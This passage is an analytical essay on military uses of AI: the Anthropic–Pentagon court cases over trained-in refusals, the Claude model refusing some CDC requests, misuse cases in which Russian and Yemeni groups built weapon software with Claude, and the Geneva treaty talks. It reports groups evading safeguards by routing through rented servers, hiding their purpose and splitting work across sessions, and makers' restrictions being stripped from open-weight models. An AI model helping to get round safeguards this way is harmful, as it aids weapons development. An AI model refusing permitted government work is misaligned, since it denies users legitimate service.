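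Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought the Pentagon had reason to worry about technical enforcement. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to engage when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

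Lin's ruling describes one such incident, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem once it found out. The incident shows that a safeguard meant for the public can interfere with legitimate government work, but not that Anthropic used training to enforce its terms against the Pentagon, which had a different model.

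The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software supplier. The court record contains no explanation of what worried the executive. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

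The judges' descriptions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different moments. Anthropic can't alter a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it could train the next version to refuse to fire weapons. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, so they would probably notice a general refusal but might miss a rare one. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware.

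That difficulty is real, but it affects every supplier. Lin wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin's findings are discouraging for a tool-only constraint. Anthropic could not watch for forbidden uses on the Pentagon's systems or cut off the Pentagon's access, so it had no more control than a drone maker has after a sale. The clause therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak or a newspaper.

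### Two laws with different definitions

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. The California case concerned Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under a law on national security systems. The Washington case concerned only the exclusion under a broader 2018 law.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
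| What that party might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Judge Lin, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a panel of three judges |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: let the exclusion continue during the case |
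| Decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In March, Judge Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about security it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The appeals judges in Washington were more cautious because the country was at war. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their April order, which weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

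In August Lin made her block permanent. She ruled that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government had acted without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also refused the government even a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Anthropic lost some claims, including its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

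The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the word does not imply a bad motive, so the law covers a supplier that openly trains restrictions into its product for honourable reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should have a meaning similar to "sabotage" and "maliciously", which come before it in the same list. That reading would exclude a company that enforces lawful terms in good faith. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

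The two courts did not contradict each other on this point. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but held that the 2018 law did not require one. The judges differed more over whether the Pentagon had considered milder measures, as both laws require. Lin found nothing in the record to show that it had. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude.

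The same article warns that the majority's reading could apply to ordinary commercial software. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government its product, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" it. If that is right, the decision gives suppliers a reason to avoid technical safeguards in particular. A refusal trained into a model is harder for a customer to ignore than a sentence in a contract, but under this reading it also makes the supplier easier for the Pentagon to exclude.

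### Speech or contract

The two courts contradicted each other on whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions, so each court had to decide whether the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had criticised it or because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to agree to the contract terms. The Pentagon had hired Anthropic in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after he gave his final refusal. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion,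 in which the majority gives little weight to Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling". Henderson did not decide what the cause was, because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion.

Lin reasoned similarly about the limits. They had been in force for two years without causing distrust, and the private negotiations had been respectful. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers, and he acted the day after Amodei's public statement. In his memo, Michael also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

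The two courts also differed on the burden of proof. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin required it to show that speech was a substantial factor, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech.

The breadth of the punishment reveals more about its motive than the timing or Michael's memo, neither of which settles the question. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and the final rejection of the contract term, and the memo listed both the contract terms and the press coverage as reasons. A dispute about a clause can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, which was all that the Washington court had to consider, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's conclusion is therefore more convincing for the measures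 that only she reviewed than for Claude's removal.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

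For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with those contractors on non-defence work.

The break was slower and less complete than the February announcements suggested. The Week reported that in late March the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

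The Justice Department also interpreted the California designation narrowly in court. A contractor could still have used Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If that system included a weapon, Claude would have helped build the weapon but not fire it, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would have covered that.

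### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the government's business, so his verdict is weak evidence. If the agreement does include such a layer, OpenAI is relying at least partly on a technical safeguard. How much it protects depends on who runs it and whether the Pentagon can have it changed or switched off.

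In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. Google didn't need any customer's agreement to do this because the pledge was a public promise rather than a contract term.

| Limit | Kind of limit | Who can change it |
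|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Contract term | Anthropic and the Pentagon together; the Pentagon can also change supplier |
| Refusals trained into Claude | Technical safeguard | Anthropic, when it trains the next model |
| OpenAI's reported safety layer | Technical safeguard | Whoever operates it, subject to the contract |
| "All lawful uses" | Reference to existing law | Congress and the courts; the Pentagon, where only its own policy applies |
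| Google's pledge on weapons | Public promise | Google alone |

Hegseth's January memo pushes every supplier towards the fourth row. A company can still negotiate technical safeguards, but any that block a lawful use would conflict with the clause the memo requires. If the Pentagon follows the memo, its AI contracts will add little to the limits it already has to obey.

Some staff at these companies would prefer stricter terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, but this did not change what their employers were willing to sell.

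The ban also made it more expensive for a supplier to insist on a limit. The agreement of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue alone by several billion dollars, at least ten times as much. That estimate comes from the party seeking relief, and the majority in Washington pointed out that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A company growing that fast can afford to lose a customer, but a smaller supplier that depends on defence contracts probably can't, and would have good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms without a public argument.

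Anthropic kept both limits in its own terms, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon broke them while it was a customer. The limits did not bind the companies that replaced Anthropic. Anthropic had leverage only because its model was good and the Pentagon needed months to replace it. That leverage shrinks as competitors' models improve, unless enough competitors insist on the same two limits.

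## AI models used by people their makers' terms exclude

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with its copy of Claude, but it can see much of what its ordinary customers do. They use Claude as a hosted model, which means their requests go to computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners operate. Anthropic can therefore refuse a request and investigate or close the account that sent it. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model's parameters, its maker can do none of this to enforce the terms of use that came with them.

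| How the user gets the model | What the maker can see | What the maker can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted on computers the maker or its partners run | Requests and answers, unless the service keeps no record of them | Refuse requests, close accounts, change the model for everyone |
| A finished copy on the customer's own systems, as with Claude Gov | Little or nothing | Stop supplying new versions, or go to court over the contract |
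| Open weights | Nothing | Change the terms of later versions, or sue a user it can identify |

### A drone swarm built with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic's ordinary terms forbid weapons design, and it does not offer Claude in Russia or China, so the users in those two countries were not allowed to use it for any purpose.

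In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably freelancers, began work in mid-May 2026 on software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. They called the project DronDoc or Serafim. They got around Anthropic's geographic block by routing their traffic through rented servers. They used Claude Code, a coding tool that runs on Claude models, to write and test the software and save it in their own files.

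In their design, the drones share information so that the swarm can keep working when parts of it fail. Vision software classifies what appears in the camera image as enemy or friendly. A small language model on board decides whether to attack, observe or return to base. If it chooses to attack, guidance software steers the drone into the target and sends the command to detonate. Another module is meant to locate enemy drone pilots from their radio links. The target categories include "person", and no human has to approve a strike.

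That fits the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. It also goes further than what Ukrainian specialists reported about the Zaporizhzhia drone, which its developers had apparently trained to find propane tanks.

The team trained the vision software on Ukrainian combat footage it had collected online. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* points out that nobody outside the team knows where the footage came from, and that it could include videos people had gathered as evidence of war crimes. The people who filmed it had no practical way to restrict its use.

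The project got as far as simulation and bench tests. The developers loaded low-level code onto real circuit boards and set up small computers similar to those investigators have found in Russian drones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm*, it is unclear whether they tested anything in the field. Even if every part worked in bench tests, the swarm might have performed badly in combat, since even Ukrainian developers, who have an army to test their drones, have struggled to make software recognise targets as well as pilots do.

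Anthropic says only that it found the team through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It linked nine accounts to the group. Eight were used only for ordinary freelance work, so the weapons work that Anthropic found apparently went through a single account. The company banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. By then the team may have had Claude's help for up to three and a half months.

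The ban ended that help, but the developers presumably still have the code that Claude Code had already produced, because it saved the code in their files, and Anthropic cannot withdraw it.

The case also shows that keeping Claude itself under human direction would help little, because the developers directed Claude throughout and used it to write software that takes people out of the decision to kill.

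Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If he is right, the shortage of engineers that has kept armed groups from building their own autonomous drones matters less than it did. But the users in all four weapons development cases already had expertise and hardware, so none of the cases shows that a group of beginners could do the same.

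Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that a hacking group used Claude in a campaign targeting more than 20 organisations. Western agencies attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic says that drone technology was a recurring target and that the group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.

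### How long a ban lasts

The Yemeni case involved a cell in the north of the country. The Houthis control most of that area, but Anthropic does not name them. The cell was working on two kinds of long-range missile and on a guided rocket that would use the kind of computer found in a phone to home in on its target in the last phase of flight. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code.

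Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, partly because the cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The cell then test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, since within hours the cell's members went back to Claude for help finding out why.

If this was a Houthi project, it is the closest case yet to a documented attempt by an armed group to automate the final stage of an attack, although a rocket is very different from a shop-bought drone. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

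Banned users can also come back. In one of the report's biological cases, Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in blocked countries covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. A user who can switch like this is limited only by the most permissive model that is good enough for the job.

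A researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming and suppressing enemy air defences. The modules ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and worked out which jamming flights to send against each. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software is a decision-support system, so a person still gives the order.

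The same researcher ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic could close the researcher's Claude account, but it had no control over that second model.

### Llama, DeepSeek and the Chinese military

Anthropic's evidence linked that researcher to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The academy had also featured in the best-known case of military work on an open-weight model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to create ChatBIT, which they designed to answer military questions and support decisions.

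Meta's terms prohibited military use. The company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had no account to close and no way to recall the model. Reuters learned of ChatBIT from an academic paper that the researchers had published, and without that paper Meta would probably never have known about it.

The paper did not establish that anyone had put ChatBIT into service. The limit that failed was the one on who could use Llama and for what. A model that answers questions is still a tool, and nothing in the case suggests that the researchers were trying to remove a person from a decision.

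A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta had good commercial and political reasons for this exception, but it turned a ban on military use into a rule about which militaries could use the model. Neither the ban nor the exception affected what the Chinese researchers could do with the copy they had.

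Some newer open models have no such ban. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict how people use the product. In October 2025 Reuters described Chinese patents, research papers and procurement notices that pointed to military interest in DeepSeek's models. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Procurement notices and product unveilings are better evidence of what armies want and manufacturers hope to sell than of working weapons.

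Developers can also transfer a hosted model's skills to an open model by training the open model on the hosted one's answers, a technique called distillation. According to WDEZ, Anthropic alleges that operators linked to Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of similar activity on a smaller scale. All three Chinese companies have released open-weight models.

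Anthropic competes with these companies, and how much their models gained is unknown. But more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent made 151 million exchanges in three months, or about 1.6 million a day. Even a maker that can watch every request may take a long time to stop a determined user.

### Scout AI and the blue truck

People with a copy of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards its maker trained into it. Scout AI, an American defence start-up, reportedly built its system on an open-weight model with the restrictions removed. The company has not disclosed which model it used, so outsiders can't check whether the licence allowed use in weapons.

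In February 2026 Scout AI (2026) released a film of its Fury Orchestrator operating in central California. An operator gave the system a written order to send a ground vehicle to a checkpoint, destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield with two drones, and confirm the result. According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed instructions to smaller models, of about 10 billion parameters each, on the vehicle and the drones. The smaller models commanded the software that steers the machines. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, and one of them blew up the truck, with no human intervention after the order.

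A language model by itself only produces text. Here, other software executed the large model's text as commands, which is roughly how Bengio and colleagues expected a user to turn a question-answering system into an agent. Scout AI also retrained its models for the job. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that developers make this type of model by starting with one that can already process images and language, then training it further on video, instructions and data from robots. According to OODA Loop, Collin Otis, Scout AI's technology chief, compared the process to recruiting an 18-year-old soldier, whose general intelligence the army can build on.

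Colby Adcock, who runs the company, said in a statement carried by NextGen Defense that the system "keeps the human at the center". The operator in this test did select one particular vehicle, so the attack might count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. But the software had to find that vehicle, and nobody checked that it had found the right one. If two blue trucks had stood near the airfield, the software would have had to choose between them.

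The film shows one success against an empty truck on a test site. Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update of the directive, told WIRED that the United States needs this kind of work to stay competitive, but that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. Scout AI says it has built in safeguards that follow US rules and the Geneva Conventions. These may be good safeguards, but Scout AI and its customers can change them without the approval of the original model's maker.

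### Whether models should be open at all

There are serious arguments for open weights despite these cases. A hosted model makes its users depend on one company and on the government that company answers to. The Pentagon objected to depending on a supplier that might restrict its product, and a small country has more reason to worry. Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers used free autopilot software that nobody could switch off. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly, for instance to measure how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

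Meta argued in 2024 that American open models should set the standard because otherwise Chinese ones would. It also said that a single outdated version of Llama mattered little to China, given how heavily it was investing in AI. The second claim was convenient for Meta, but DeepSeek's success has made it more convincing. By 2025 the Chinese army had capable open models from its own country, so losing Llama would have made little difference to it.

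That defence is strongest when anyone can already download an equally capable model. It is weak for a model well ahead of the rest, because releasing it gives every user something new and the maker can't take it back if the result is worse than expected. It also does less to excuse releases that help groups with few engineers, such as the Yemeni cell, which apparently needed someone else's model, whereas China can train its own.

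Hosting a model does not always keep out people the maker's terms exclude, since all six of Anthropic's weapons cases involved a hosted model. But hosting gives the maker a chance to notice such use, and the maker can then make the work slower and more expensive.

### Counting only those who were caught

Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of its account. The National (2026) quotes a complaint on X that the company makes claims that "cannot be verified" and the media repeat them without question. Rzeczpospolita's *Claude na wojnie. Anthropic pokazał jak Chiny i Rosja wykorzystują jego AI* reports that Łukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher, wrote that the cases read like a product presentation, though not one the sales department would have wanted. WDBO reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a story about how much engineering Claude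 can do might help the sale.

The core of the Russian case is believable because the same story includes much that a company about to sell shares would rather leave out, such as users in banned countries and safeguards that failed for weeks. The team's identity and its progress towards a working weapon are less certain, because Anthropic inferred both from what the developers typed and uploaded. Anthropic could not verify the developers' claim that they had funding from Russia's defence ministry.

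The report is much weaker evidence of how common such projects are. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical, and Martin notes that the company gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. A separate Anthropic study covers a larger sample, 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. But it too includes only people whom the company's filters or investigators found, and the most careful users are the least likely to be found.

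Anthropic could estimate how many weapons projects it misses by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated filters find 40 projects in a year and investigators working separately find 30, with 12 on both lists. The filters caught 12 of the investigators' 30, or 40%. If they catch the same share of all projects, there are about 100 in total, of which the company found 58 and missed about 42. The true total would probably be higher, because users who can hide from the filters are likely to hide well from investigators too.

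In a more direct test, staff would open accounts without telling the investigators, attempt harmless imitations of a weapons project, and record how many the company catches and how quickly. Without such a figure, a rise in reported cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic recently added filters for weapons work, so it may find more projects next year even if fewer people attempt them.

No company can produce even a partial count of the misuse of open-weight models. Evidence comes from papers that users publish, procurement notices that governments leave online, and readable computers found in wreckage. Anthropic's six cases therefore can't show whether people misuse hosted models more or less than open ones.

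## International limits: the Geneva talks and earlier weapons bans

A treaty could bind many armies at once, whereas a company's terms bind only its customers and an army can rewrite its own directive. Governments have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 they agreed to draft an instrument by 2028, but they left open whether it will be legally binding.

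### How the convention works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and each state decides which ones to join. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the weapons the protocols cover.

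The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as countries that have repeatedly used this rule to block treaty talks. A state could instead let the others write a protocol and not join it. But if most countries joined, that state's allies might refuse to buy or host weapons they had banned.

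The consensus rule also keeps the main producers in the talks. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore's delegate argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That is a good argument for patience, but waiting for those states to agree lets them decide how long a treaty is delayed.

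Under most proposals, a treaty would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets or the area they search. The Red Cross wants a wider ban. Its working paper for the expert group's last session (ICRC, 2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing others to attack only "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a petrol station can become a lawful target only through its use, purpose or location. Under the Red Cross rule, an army could not send an autonomous drone to find and attack petrol stations, even those that fuelled enemy lorries.

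### What the expert group agreed in September

A group of governmental experts spent three years, including 30 days of formal meetings, drafting elements of a possible instrument. In September 2026 it adopted its final report by consensus, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, sets out prohibitions and restrictions, requires human judgement and control, and includes measures on risk and accountability.

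The definition in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Like the Pentagon's definition, it leaves out target lock. The draft adds that a system still counts as autonomous even if a person sets the parameters of its targets. The chair was still reworking this paragraph of the draft the day before the group adopted its report, so the final wording may differ.

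The text lost much of its detail in the final week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Brazil's delegate complained that it also did not recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC (2026) had asked states to keep the draft's clause on such weapons because it puts the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

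The chair of the Geneva talks removed a draft paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. He explained, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. The omission matters because a rule on transfers is the part of a treaty that could most directly limit who gets these weapons next. Armenia's delegate regretted that the revised draft did not address the risk of buyers diverting them.

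The remaining text gives states a lot of freedom. Italy's delegate said people exercise human judgement and control "directly or indirectly", and a commander who picks a grid square could claim to exercise it indirectly. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated on the last day its understanding that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The prohibitions may also add little, because if they cover only weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, they repeat an existing rule.

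### What the November conference decided

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the review conference in November with a proposal to start treaty negotiations. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries supported binding rules and that Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on the Saturday.

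Under the compromise, the expert group will spend two years drafting an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that participants agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the agreed verb as "elaborate". Anews reports that the group may recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. But the parties would then have to accept that recommendation by consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 could block a treaty in 2028.

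Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because existing law fully applies to these weapons. He added that the weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how to keep human control over them. Accurate software might harm fewer civilians than a tired pilot with poor information, depending on how reliable and predictable the software is. The final text no longer mentions reliability or predictability.

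The United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. At the September meeting, its delegate nevertheless praised the experts' work and asked for it to continue under a mandate of several years, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practices. The delegate named two unfinished subjects: how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The second is a real gap because a software update can make a weapon autonomous, but negotiators could settle the question while writing a treaty.

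Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In earlier rounds Israel argued, as they do, that existing law is enough. China's position is less definite. Its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not call for a treaty. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined by features such as being impossible to stop once launched. A ban this narrow would not cover most of the drones now in development.

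Ukraine's position is less clear. It was not one of the seven sponsors, and the press accounts of the conference do not name it among the opponents. It has more to lose than most states from a limit that Russia might ignore, and its government was already discussing how to relax its own ban on full autonomy.

The seven sponsors had given their reasons in September. Austria's delegate warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law differently, and that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. New Zealand's delegate wanted shared obligations that would last. Panama's delegate proposed that the group meet for at most five days if it was only going to repeat itself. The Red Cross wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate because autonomous weapons are hard to predict, which makes it hard for their users to protect civilians. After the conference,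 the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

The Red Cross also pointed to the General Assembly in New York, where no country has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved, according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 156 states supported the previous year's resolution. Support was just as broad in 2023, when 164 states voted in favour, five against and eight abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But the requests have become more ambitious. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general for a report, while the 2025 text from the UN General Assembly asked the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". The votes are not binding, but they show that a treaty written outside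 the CCW would have many potential members.

### The same drone with different software

Any treaty that allows target lock but restricts autonomous target selection has to distinguish between the two kinds of drone. The Hindustan Times points out that both can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered how states might check compliance in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Their options include intrusive inspections, limits on a system's physical features, rules about observable behaviour, and controls on computing hardware. Hardware controls suit large AI models better than drones that run on consumer boards, which export rules do not cover.

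Inspectors could look for forbidden software by checking a random sample of an army's drones. If one in a hundred carried it, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the army owned ten thousand drones or a million. But the inspectors would learn only what was on the drones that day. One of the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight, according to the Hindustan Times, and an army could change the software on small drones after the inspectors left.

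Inspecting the software would also be difficult. A good target-lock program already recognises vehicles, so inspectors would have to find the setting that determines whether a person or the program marks the target. An army would be reluctant to show inspectors what its software can recognise, because an enemy who learned this could build better decoys.

An attack drone destroys its own records when it explodes, but with target lock the pilot marks the target while the link still works, so the control station could save the image, the time and the mark. If the station had no mark for something a drone hit, investigators would have reason to suspect that the software chose the target. To guard against later changes, the army could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral body and keep the log itself secret until an investigation. These records would not stop an army from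 inventing marks at the time or leaving out some launches. The scheme would also need a state willing to be investigated, and the September text had dropped even the general reference to traceability.

Limits on targets and areas are easier to check if they apply to every drone that flies without a live link to its pilot. If a treaty banned all strikes by these drones in towns away from the front, investigators would have to establish where the drone hit and whether a pilot could still see and stop it, but not who chose the target. Armies would give up more under such a rule, because it would restrict target lock as well as autonomous selection. A rule that allowed autonomous drones to strike only tanks, but left piloted drones unrestricted, would be harder to enforce, because a pilot who mistook a civilian lorry for a military one could leave the same wreck as a drone that broke the rule.

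Wreckage can show that nobody could have contacted a drone after launch, as with Russia's later V2U. A treaty could use such evidence by requiring every armed drone that can recognise objects to carry a working receiver. But a government could fit a receiver and never use it. It could also encrypt the drone's computer, which the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone had not done. Investigators would also get this evidence only after somebody had launched the drone.

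Together, these methods could reveal an army that regularly broke the rules, but they would seldom prove who chose the target in a single strike.

### Lasers, landmines and nuclear locks

A weapons ban can succeed even when compliance is hard to verify. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, has no inspection system. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but permits lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if these sometimes injure eyes. The distinction depends on what the designer intended, which is at least as hard for outsiders to check as a drone's software.

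The ban has largely held anyway. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. A Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale in 1995, but no army had come to depend on them. Soldiers could already shoot an enemy they could see well enough to blind, and they could still use weaker lasers to dazzle him.

The 1997 landmine treaty required more of them, and its rule resembles a limit on autonomy because it depends on whether a person decides to fire the weapon. It bans mines that explode because a person steps on or comes near them. A Claymore, a small directional mine, is legal if a soldier watches the target and fires it by wire, but the same mine is illegal if he attaches a tripwire that the victim sets off.

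The mine treaty also shows a way around the consensus rule. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only on tighter restrictions on mines, so Canada and other governments negotiated a full ban outside the CCW. More than 160 states joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out.

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which had used mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine could not do the same, because the treaty delays a state's withdrawal until it is no longer at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this. Most members have stayed, but the states that left were among those with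 the most reason to want mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, and a clause against leaving in wartime would not be enough to solve it.

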